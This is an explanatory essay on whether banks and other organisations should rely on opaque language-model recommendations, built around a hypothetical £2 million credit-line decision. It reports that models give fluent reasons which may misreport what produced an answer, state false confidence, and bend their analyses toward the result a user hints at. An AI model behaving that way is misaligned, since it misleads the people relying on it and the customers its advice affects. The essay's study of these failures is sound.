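# Whether organisations should trust AI recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect

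## What it means to rely on a recommendation without seeing its reasoning

An AI recommendation is a computer system's proposal for what to do in a particular case, such as whether to grant a loan or which patient a doctor should see first. Banks, hospitals, companies and public bodies now receive many such recommendations, some of them from large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can take in a long file of documents and return advice in fluent prose, but nobody in the organisation, and often nobody at the company that built the model, can trace the steps that led from the documents to the advice. This is usually called opacity. Whether an organisation should act on opaque advice depends partly on technical questions about how such systems work and what tests can reveal, and partly on what the organisation owes to the people its decisions affect.

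In a hypothetical case, a bank officer gives a language model a company's file and asks whether to renew its £2 million credit line. The output is "decline", followed by three reasons: the company's profit margins have narrowed for two years, a single buyer accounts for much of its revenue, and it paid late twice in the past twelve months. All three facts are in the file, and the officer might well have given the same reasons, but the officer cannot see whether those facts influenced the model's recommendation.

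### How a language model arrives at "decline"

In the technical sense, a language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write an answer, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete.

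The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into four stages. In the first, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The second stage does the same with a collection of instructions and suitable responses. The third uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one of which a person or another model preferred, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred one more likely. The last stage sets problems that take several steps and have a clear right answer, as in mathematics, and rewards the network for solving them.

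That last stage is a poor fit for deciding whether to renew a particular credit line, because no answer key exists on the day of the decision. The third stage is more relevant. It rewards the response that a judge preferred on reading it, and a judge may well prefer a firm verdict with three tidy reasons to a hesitant one, even if the hesitation was warranted. So the fluency of the three reasons is weak evidence for the verdict, because training would tend to produce fluent reasons whether or not the verdict was right.

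When the officer submits the file, the weights stay as they are and the file becomes part of the text from which the network computes its probabilities. This is why the description of a language model as a random text generator trained on the internet is accurate about its parts and still misleading. The output depends on the customer's accounts as well as on old web pages. (It cannot depend on facts about the customer that appear in neither, which is a separate and serious difficulty.)

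The randomness comes in at the end, when the program picks a token. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture of summer 2026 sets out the usual ways of picking. A program can always take the most probable token. It can draw from the full list, at the risk of picking something absurd from the long tail; the lecture's joke example continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Or it can draw from the likeliest tokens only. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If s(w) is the score that the network gives to token w, the probability of drawing it is

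P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens w′. At T = 1 these are the network's own probabilities, and as T falls the favourite takes a larger and larger share.

Suppose that when the network reaches its verdict, it gives "decline" a probability of 0.6 and "renew" 0.4. These figures are invented, but nothing the officer can see in the answer would rule them out. At a temperature of 1, about four runs in ten would return "renew". At 0.5, the probability of "decline" rises to 0.69, and as the temperature approaches zero, the program returns "decline" every time. The bank then has a repeatable answer but loses the only outward sign that the verdict was close, which is disagreement between runs. Some models do not let users set the temperature. When Vardi and Sedoc (2026) tested seven language models in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6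 Sol accepted no temperature setting.

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so if it writes "decline" first, the reasons that follow are continuations of a text that already contains that answer. If it had sampled "renew" instead, it would have gone on to give reasons for renewing, probably just as fluently. Many current models write out some working before they answer, but that working may also misreport what produced the answer.

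Banks had automated help with such decisions long before language models. A conventional scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number such as a probability of default. A toy version, again with invented figures, could use the number of late payments in the past year (L), debt as a multiple of annual earnings (D), and the number of times that earnings cover the interest bill (C):

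total = −3 + 0.8L + 0.5D − 0.3C

A customer with two late payments, debt of three times earnings and interest covered four times has a total of −1.1. The standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + exp(−total)), converts that to a 25% probability of default. If the bank's limit is 20%, the answer is "decline". With one late payment instead of two, the probability would have been 13% and the answer "renew". Anyone with a calculator can check this, and can also see that the customer's dependence on a single buyer had no effect, because the formula doesn't include it. A language model can consider everything in the file, which makes it attractive to the bank, but it gives the officer no line of arithmetic showing how much the single buyer counted.

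### Relying and trusting

If the officer turns the customer down because of the output, the bank has relied on the recommendation, whatever its staff believe about language models. Relying on a recommendation means acting on it. Trust is an attitude, a readiness to rely on recommendations without checking each one, and it is warranted only if there are good grounds for it. An officer who reworks the accounts before every refusal may rely on the model without trusting it.

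The classic account of the difference between trust and reliance is Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that to trust people is to rely on their good will, whereas one can merely rely on their habits, their fears or their interest in making a profit. Customers may have to keep buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves: "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Baier's other example is Kant, whose routine was so regular that his neighbours used it as a clock. If Kant had slept in, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. On this account, a bank can rely on a language model as the neighbours relied on Kant, but it makes sense to speak of trusting the model only if the model can bear the bank good will. Many philosophers since Baier have dropped the emphasis on good will but kept the view that only agents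 can be trusted.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, disagrees. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and Nguyen accepts this as real trust, which means relying on something while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside Baier's. It is the more useful one for an organisation deciding how to handle a machine, because the bank's exposure changes when its officers stop checking. Nguyen also observes that a climber with an old rope learns little from the manufacturer's good intentions about whether the rope will still hold. Similarly, the bank learns little from a vendor's reputation about how a model will handle its files.

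Baier's notion of trust still applies in the loan case, but to the customer's relationship with the bank. The customer may trust the bank in this full sense, expecting it to give the renewal fair consideration. If the officer passes on a verdict that nobody examined, the customer has a complaint that Kant's neighbours would not have had.

How much people say they trust a system is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes the judgement that a system deserves trust, the attitude of trust, and behaviour. The three often diverge. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their own judgements about as much after advice from either. Other people report that they trust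 a system and then do not use it. Moral advice differs from credit decisions, but the finding suggests that a bank monitoring reliance on a credit model would learn more from counting how often its officers depart from the model's recommendations than from asking them how they feel about it.

### Why nobody can follow the steps

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people, such as credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, when the person looking at the system lacks the training to understand it. The third is the way machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate. Burrell wrote before today's language models existed, but the bank officer faces all three sources at once, and each needs a different remedy.

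A contract can remove much of the secrecy. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, customers can only send and receive text, and outsiders do not know the details of its training. A bank with enough bargaining power could demand documentation, test results and notice of changes. It could also choose an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on its own machines. A course would deal with lack of training, at least for the few staff who need to know what a token probability is, and an officer who has taken it will no longer mistake the three reasons for a record of the computation.

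Neither remedy addresses complexity. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, and computing a single token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 13,000 years to reproduce the first token of the answer. Even if the bank had every weight on its own disk and a team of specialists to examine them, nobody there would have followed the computation that led to "decline".

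Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys was writing about scientific computer simulations, most of which he held to be too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. The claim extends easily to language models. Secrecy and lack of training are temporary obstacles for some people, but a model's scale makes it opaque to everyone.

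How much this matters depends on which steps are relevant, and Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that this creates a dilemma for the definition. If a computation is described coarsely, it has few steps, and people can know their results. If it is described finely, it has far too many steps for people to know, but it is doubtful that each single addition is relevant to anything. In the loan case, the coarsest description has one step, from file to verdict, and the officer has seen both. The finest has hundreds of billions of multiplications per token, which no reasonable officer would want to inspect.

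Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems more useful to an organisation. The officer's complaint was that nobody could say whether the late payments mattered, or whether the verdict would have been the same without them, not that the arithmetic was missing. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also treats opacity as a matter of degree, and if that is right, better tools could reduce it without anyone ever following every step. Beisbart mentions Newman's more optimistic view that careful software construction might avoid the opacity of simulations altogether. That is harder to believe of a neural network, because people write only the training procedure, which then sets the weights.

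A contract, a course and better tools each remove an obstacle to inspecting an AI's reasoning, but the impossibility Humphreys describes remains after all three. This leaves open whether an organisation can still reasonably rely on the AI's recommendations. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and display before believing what it shows.

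### Four questions in one

When a manager at the bank asks "can we trust it?", the question may mean any of the following:

- Is the system usually right?
- Is it right in this case?
- Can we tell why it gave this answer?
- Can we justify acting on the answer to others, such as the customer, a regulator or a court?

Later sections address these questions, which need to be kept separate from the start because evidence that answers one often doesn't answer the others.

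Suppose the model's past recommendations on renewals had been right 95 times in 100. That would be a good reason to listen to it, but this recommendation could still be one of the wrong ones. The officer might know something relevant, for instance that the customer signed a second large buyer last week and nobody has updated the file.

Vardi and Sedoc tried to assess individual recommendations. They gave seven models 100 choices between two options, none with a checkable answer. They then repeated each question ten times and varied its presentation, for example by swapping the order of the options. If a model's preference reversed even once, they classed the recommendation as having no warrant. This happened to 25 of the 100 recommendations from GPT-5.6 Sol, the steadiest of the seven, and to 81 of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. The models' stated confidence could be badly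 wrong. When asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, two models stated 100% confidence, then reversed their choice when the question was repeated and reworded.

Failing a recommendation for one reversal in more than a dozen attempts is strict, and Vardi and Sedoc accept that a model's answers may reasonably vary when the options are close. On a further set of questions, for which experts had chosen the preferred option in advance, every recommendation that stayed the same when the question was repeated and reworded matched the experts' choice. But this kind of test can only detect inconsistency, so a model that lacks the news about the second buyer could return "decline" a hundred times in a row and still pass.

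Knowing why a system gave an answer is also different from knowing that the answer is right. The toy scoring formula fully explains its verdict, but it may predict default poorly because it ignores the single buyer. An opaque model could predict default better.

A refusal can be correct because the customer would have defaulted, yet the bank may be unable to justify it if it cannot tell the customer the reasons for it or cannot show that none of them was improper. A bank that examined the file carefully, renewed the credit line for reasons it could state, and then lost the £2 million could still defend its decision to its supervisor.

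## What a general model does not know about a particular organisation

The officer's news that the customer has signed a second large buyer is local knowledge, meaning a fact about one organisation, its people, clients, rules or history that public text does not contain. People who distrust AI advice often build their case on such facts. A random text generator trained on the internet, they argue, cannot know how things stand here. Erin Morrow makes a version of this case in Esri Canada's *AI is not the shortcut people think it is*, an article published by a mapping-software company. Applied to the loan, the argument runs:

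1. The model's output is random.
2. The model learned from public text, which contains next to nothing about this customer or this bank.
3. A good decision on this credit line depends on local knowledge.
4. So the bank should not trust the model's recommendation.

The conclusion does not follow, even if all three premises are true. The argument assumes that a model can use only what it learned in training, but it can also use the customer's file, which it receives as input. Still, each premise has something right in it, and the argument can be repaired.

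### How much the randomness matters

Take a file on which the model returns "decline" in 80% of runs and "renew" in the other 20%. The chance that two runs disagree is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The bank can bring this down by running the file five times and taking the majority. The chance of at least three "declines" in five is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94,

and two such panels of five disagree only about 11% of the time. Closer cases benefit less. If the model favours "decline" by 60 to 40, a majority of five returns it just 68% of the time.

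This procedure makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If the customer would have repaid, a single run on the 80:20 file gives the right answer one time in five, while the majority of five runs gives it about one time in seventeen. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer on a file more likely to be chosen, so it improves accuracy only where that answer is correct.

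Removing randomness altogether has the same limitation. The toy scoring formula ignores dependence on a single buyer, so it will approve a company whose only buyer is about to collapse, however many times it is run. There is some evidence of the same pattern in language models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after allowing for their benchmark scores. The study measured consistency across different questions rather than repeated runs, but a bank could easily mistake either for accuracy. More randomness also need not mean more error. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of clinical predictions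 hardly changed with the temperature setting.

The 80% figure is invented but plausible. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare cases to 19 model configurations, ten times each. Depending on the question, the typical model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs. The questions had five or seven possible answers, so many of the differing answers may have been only one step away on the scale, whereas a choice between "renew" and "decline" has no answers in between.

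Inconsistency matters to the bank, even though it is weak evidence about correctness, because it is unfair and invites abuse. Two companies with identical files have a 32% chance of opposite outcomes, and the one that lost its credit line has a grievance even if either decision was defensible. An officer who wants to keep the customer can also run the file again. After five runs, the chance of at least one "renew" is 67%, and after ten it is 89%. A bank that allows repeated runs should fix their number in advance and keep all the results.

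### Variation with the sampling switched off

The same request can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes the answer repeatable. This happens because computers store the numbers in a neural network to limited precision, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

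Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this affects the answers users receive. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The bank's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The lab sent an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, then first differed over Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

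The fix makes the model slower, increasing the time for the lab's test workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

Like batching, reusing earlier calculations can change a model's answer to an identical request. Servers commonly reuse calculations when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect without batching by sending requests one at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was switched off, but when it was on, the answer could depend on whether the server had reused the calculations or redone them. For one small model working through 80 multi-step tasks, runs with reused and redone calculations diverged in 37%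 of tasks at ordinary precision and in 82.5% when the weights had been compressed to save memory. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. A bank that tracked only its overall error rate would miss such changes, though the customers affected might notice them.

These tiny numerical differences matter mainly in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that they varied negligibly near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. A finely balanced credit verdict falls in that range. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 takes no temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. A bank that uses such a model can find out how consistent the model's answers are only by repeating requests.

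Recommendations can also vary for reasons other than chance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, distinguishes the random drawing of tokens from changes in the model's input. If the system looks up the customer's records before answering, the officer's Monday and Thursday requests may look identical on screen but differ in content. Fixing the random draw does not remove this variation, and the bank would not always want to remove it. If somebody recorded the second buyer on Wednesday, Thursday's answer should take that into account. To tell a good change from an arbitrary one, the bank has to store the exact input with each recommendation.

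The randomness premise is therefore true of most systems in use, to a degree the bank can measure and mostly control. It is a good reason for logging and repeated runs, but it gives almost no support to the claim that the model doesn't know local facts.

### What public text supplies

A model learns from public text what late payments and narrowing margins usually mean for a lender. A new loan officer learns the same things from textbooks, and lenders don't treat that as a disqualification. General lessons become a problem when they are used in place of missing local facts.

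*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) shows this happening with consumer brands. When products were otherwise identical, the models it tested recommended well-known brands almost every time. When the products differed in quality at all, that dominance disappeared, and the products' characteristics explained 82% of the variation in the recommendations. The models relied on what they had absorbed in training mainly when the input gave them no other basis for choosing. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) makes a related point about business strategy, that language models are reliably competent at only some strategic tasks because they are sensitive to how often things occur in their training data.

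Suppose the bank accepts dependence on a single buyer if the customer has insured its invoices. If the input includes neither this rule nor the insurance policy, the output will probably reflect the general view among lenders on the web that depending on a single buyer is a concern. That advice is sound in general but may be wrong here, and a reader could not tell it apart from a judgement about this customer.

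So the premise about public text matters only when local facts do not properly inform the model's recommendation. That can happen in four ways, each needing a different remedy.

### Facts on record that never reach the model

If the relationship manager emailed a colleague about the second buyer, the fact is somewhere in the bank's systems, but the officer attached only the credit file. The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching the organisation's documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. In a common design, a program splits the documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the officer's question, then adds the passages with the closest lists to the model's input.

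The search finds text that resembles the question, so a question about credit risk can miss an email reading "Hartley's signed this morning", though that email may matter more than anything in the file. The search may also lack permission to read mailboxes, often for good reason. An answer based on nine of the ten relevant documents reads just like one based on all ten. Current models accept very long inputs, so a bank can avoid some of these misses by supplying the customer's entire record, but somebody still has to decide what the record includes.

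The other common remedy is fine-tuning, further training on the organisation's own documents or past decisions. It changes the weights, so it suits things that rarely change, such as the bank's vocabulary or the layout of its credit memos. It is poorly suited to keeping a model up to date, because a model that the bank fine-tuned in January will contain nothing about a contract signed in June. Staff also cannot open the weights to look up or correct a fact. Avini and Trez (2026) add in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* that a fine-tuned model inherits the gaps and biases of its training documents, and that retrieval can likewise be no better than the records it searches. They have an interest in finding fault with the standard remedies, since theirs is a position paper and Avini works for a company in this market, but this point is hard to dispute.

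### Facts that nobody wrote down

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners could not run an economy well because so much depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include the shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on half-loaded steamers and the estate agent who deals almost entirely in temporary opportunities. Statistics cannot capture facts like these, so Hayek wanted the people who have them to make the decisions. A model working from a credit file is in some ways like a planner working from national statistics.

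Hayek also accepted that the person on the spot needs to know something about the wider economy, and thought that prices supplied this knowledge in condensed form. A general model might similarly help a bank officer who knows the customer very well but has little idea how other companies fared after two years of narrowing margins.

Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is easy to put into words. The officer could have told the model about the second buyer in one sentence, but nothing prompted them to. A simple remedy is to add a box to the form where the officer writes, before the model runs, what they know about the customer that isn't in the file.

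Polanyi described a harder problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. An experienced officer may likewise feel uneasy after a meeting with the customer's finance director but be unable to point to anything said that caused it. Forms do not capture this kind of knowledge, so a model cannot retrieve it.

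Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, respond with a structured interview. The expert classifies combinations of factors as acceptable or not, and the answers become a decision model that the language model can use. Twenty yes-or-no factors produce more than a million combinations, too many to ask about one by one, so Kovalerchuk and Fegley reduce the number of questions by assuming that improving one factor never makes the overall decision worse. In the loan case, the factors might be stable margins, more than one large buyer and no late payments, which gives eight combinations. If the officer would renew for a company with stable margins and neither of the other two strengths, the three combinations that add one or both must also be acceptable, and the interviewer does not need to ask about them.

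Classifying a case is easier than stating a rule, so this captures some of what Polanyi's expert knows but cannot put into words. However, it depends on the assumption, which has exceptions in lending. For example, a sudden jump in sales just before the year-end looks like an improvement but may be a warning.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) report a more surprising result from working with records of what experts did. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, examples from a dataset of 700 exchanges in which a young pupil made a mistake in mathematics and an expert teacher replied. GPT-4o wrote out the steps that the experts appeared to follow. The researchers then asked 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes. Some had no guidance, some used the method that expert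 tutors had described in interviews, and others used guides written by GPT-4o. Novices with a guide drawn from the experts' replies came closer to the experts' scores than novices with the experts' own account of their method.

This is direct evidence against the claim that a general model can never get at unwritten local knowledge, but the result may not carry over from tutoring to lending. The scores measured how useful, caring and human the replies seemed, with GPT-4o itself as the main judge (the team checked its ratings against those of experienced tutors), and further analysis suggested that the guide had captured how experts communicate. A bank with several thousand past renewals could try the same approach, and might well recover rules that its best officers follow but can't state. It would also recover their bad habits. If the officers had been quietly harder on businesses from one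 part of town, the recovered rule might include that. Past decisions also leave out anything that has happened since they were made.

### Records that conflict

Some organisations have written everything down, but in more than one version. A bank's shared drive may hold two credit policies labelled "final", one of which the bank withdrew two years ago. Retrieval may return both, or only the withdrawn one because its wording is closer to the question.

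Morrow's main objection is that a company's files contain good and bad examples of everything, and a general model cannot tell which are which. In Esri Canada's illustration, Contract A made excellent margins and Contract B lost a lot of money. Beth, the chief operating officer, knows why, but to a language model "both are equally valid examples". The same applies to the work of an employee dismissed for poor performance, or tax advice from the wrong jurisdiction.

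Morrow overstates the point slightly. A current model can certainly work out that Contract B lost money if the accounts are in its input. But the accounts may not explain why, and the reason determines whether the next contract should resemble Contract B. Authority is also different from quality. The withdrawn policy lost its authority because of a decision made elsewhere, perhaps in a meeting, not because of anything in its text.

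A firm's vocabulary can conflict with general usage in the same way. Avini and Trez give the example of a "qualified opportunity", a sales term that a firm may define quite differently from general business writing. If the bank's definition of "late" allows ten days' grace, one of the customer's two late payments may not count as late.

To fix this, people have to do the dull work of dating documents, naming an owner for each, removing expired ones, and stating which source prevails when two disagree. Morrow regards this as the "hard yards" that companies hope AI will spare them. A language model can help by listing contradictions between documents, but someone with the authority to resolve them must do so.

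### Facts that reach the model and change nothing

In the last failure, the organisation retrieves the right fact and puts it in the input, but the model gives the same answer it would have given without that fact.

The best-known evidence is a 2026 study by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, which Rogelberg (2026) described for Fortune in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The researchers gave seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, business dilemmas with two options, such as whether to favour long-term or short-term growth and whether to use technology to replace workers or assist them. Across 15,000 simulations, the models usually chose the same strategies, the ones with fashionable names, although advice fitted to each company should have varied. The researchers called this "trendslop".

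*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) compared seven models on seven dilemmas, with 50 runs per model for each dilemma. It also reports more than 15,000 trials, on ChatGPT alone, that tested whether better prompts or more context would shift the model's preferences. On two of the dilemmas, whether to compete through distinctiveness or low prices and whether to assist workers or replace them, no change of prompt moved the answers by as much as 2%. Descriptions of the company, some of them detailed, shifted the share of fashionable answers by 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. On the five dilemmas that did respond to prompting, swapping the order of the two options cut the share of fashionable answers by 19%.

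That last comparison is the most damaging. The order of the options should not matter, but it seems to have mattered more than the facts about the company, although the two figures may not cover the same dilemmas.

The clustering is weaker evidence. The right answers to such dilemmas need not split evenly, although the researchers treat an even split as the mark of a neutral adviser. Perhaps most companies *should* think long-term. The study had no independent record of which option suited which company, so it cannot show how often the advice was bad. It does show that the advice was insensitive to context, so if the same answer suits both a bank and a construction company, that may be luck.

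Other studies found that context changes models' answers substantially. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) gave several models standard questionnaires about business ethics and green supply chains. They then asked the models to answer as an employee of a company with one of four cultures, such as one that prizes teamwork or one that prizes competition and results. The descriptions of culture substantially changed the answers, which shows that models can respond to an organisation's circumstances. The vanishing brand preferences in *Incumbent Advantage* suggest the same. The questionnaire result does not overturn the strategy study, because playing an employee in a questionnaire is easier than weighing a fact in a decision.

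One reading that fits all three is that supplied facts affect a model's recommendation most when they are clearly relevant to the choice, as a difference in product quality is, or when the prompt tells the model to adopt a point of view. They have less effect when they are background, such as the company's industry and size, and the options have names with strong associations in business writing. If so, mentioning the second buyer should be fairly likely to change the verdict, since it directly contradicts one of the three reasons for declining. A general description of the bank's appetite for risk may have less effect. This is a conjecture, and a bank would need to test it on its own files by adding the fact and seeing whether the verdict changes.

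A model can also respond too readily to hints about what the user wants. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, built an artificial dataset of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so that they knew the true effect of the mergers. They asked fourteen models to analyse it, with and without hints about the result the user hoped for. The hints shifted the conclusions even though the data stayed the same, and the models that did best without hints were often among the most easily swayed. An officer who adds "we'd really like to keep this customer" may therefore change the model's recommendation without giving it any information about the customer's ability to pay.

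### Outside consultants lack local knowledge too

Companies have long hired consultants who start out knowing little about the organisation. If that ignorance disqualified an adviser, it would rule out those consultants as well as AI models. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models with a new MBA graduate or junior consultant who repeats what is popular, a comparison that may reflect poorly on both. Rogelberg discusses the study alongside *The Big Con*, in which the economists Mazzucato and Collington argue that consultants often provide only an "impression of value".

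That is a fair reply to the argument in its original form, because advisers normally start without local knowledge. What matters is how they then acquire it. A competent consultant spends the first weeks interviewing staff, notices that the sales director's description doesn't match the accounts, and asks why. The bank officer's model made its recommendation from a single file. This difference is partly due to how the bank uses the model. The officer could first ask it to list what information is missing, and current models can produce a sensible list. But a model that only receives documents cannot come across something that nobody thought to mention, as a consultant might when walking through the warehouse.

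A consultant who favours fashionable strategies too readily misleads a few clients at a time. If seven leading models share that weakness, they can mislead many competing companies at once, and asking a second model for a second opinion tells those companies very little.

Companies do not usually let consultants decide. They discuss the consultant's report with people who know the business, and ignore some of it. Treating a language model like a consultant would mean reviewing its recommendations in the same way rather than accepting them unchecked.

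### The broken leg

Someone who knows a local fact still has to judge whether it justifies overruling the recommendation. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared expert judgement with simple formulas. In the example, a formula predicts very reliably whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to have shown up in the data, so anyone sensible would ignore its prediction.

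The officer who knows about the second buyer seems to be in the same position. But Meehl recognised that people see too many broken-leg exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, reviewing the research in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), concluded that when clinicians are free to overrule a formula, they do so too often, and their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Similarly, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with worse recruits.

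People are sometimes right to overrule a computer. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts in four companies where managers could adjust the computer's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. A plausible explanation is that managers make large changes when they have definite news, and small ones because they feel they ought to contribute something.

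An officer needs strong evidence to justify overruling the system. Suppose, as before, that the system has been right on 95 renewals in 100. When there are only two options, overruling makes sense only if the recommendation is more likely wrong than right in this particular case. Before the officer adds any private knowledge, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is right. To bring those odds to even, the officer's fact must be 19 times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a good feeling about the new finance director does not. The bank should require even stronger evidence for changing "decline" to "renew", because losing £2 million costs much more than losing a customer.

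The second buyer falls in between. If the contract is large enough and the buyer pays on time, it removes one of the three stated reasons for declining, but the narrowing margins and late payments remain. A reasonable rule would let the officer overrule the model based on a specific fact that was missing from the input, provided the officer writes it down and a colleague can check it. After a year or two, the bank could then check whether its officers' exceptions had turned out better than the recommendations they replaced.

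The officer's situation differs from Meehl's in two ways. First, a formula cannot use a fact it has no term for, whereas the officer can tell a language model about the second buyer and run the file again. This is an advantage over the toy scoring formula, provided that the new fact changes the answer when it should. Second, the warnings against overruling come mostly from formulas and tests with a measured record of success, and they don't justify the same deference to a general model that nobody has tested on the bank's own renewals. The figure of 95 in 100 was a supposition, and nobody knows how often such a model is right, so an officer who overrules it is not defying 19-to-1 odds.

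### The version that survives

The argument does better without the randomness and the internet. A stronger version would go like this:

1. Some decisions depend on facts about the organisation or its customers that may be missing from the model's input, or that may be present without affecting the answer as they should.
2. The recommendation usually reads the same whether or not this has happened.
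3. So for those decisions, the organisation should not trust the recommendation unless somebody with local knowledge has checked what went into it, or results on similar cases show that such failures rarely lead to a wrong answer.

This version of the argument would apply equally to a consultant's report or a scoring formula, and its strength depends on the decision. For a small overdraft, where the bank has complete records and thousands of similar cases, local surprises are rare and cost little, and the system's results will probably justify trusting it. The argument is strong for a £2 million credit line to a company that an officer has known for ten years. Even then, it is an argument against trusting the recommendation, and an officer who has added the second buyer to the file, confirmed which credit policy is in force and asked colleagues what else they know may still act on "decline".

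## Explanations computed from a model's inputs, and models simple enough to read

An officer who has checked the file and is ready to follow a recommendation to decline may still want to know how much the late payments counted. The officer can read this directly from the toy scoring formula, but many lenders use models that nobody can read, such as several hundred decision trees whose outputs are combined. Researchers have developed methods that run such a model many times on altered inputs and compute an explanation from the results. The other option is to use a model that people can read.

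### Sharing out a risk score

The best-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs, usually known as features, and the winnings are its output. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have this customer's values and the other features take values from a reference group, such as the bank's past customers. With n features in all, feature i gets

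φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. This amounts to adding the features one at a time, noting how much the output changes when feature i joins, and averaging over every possible order.

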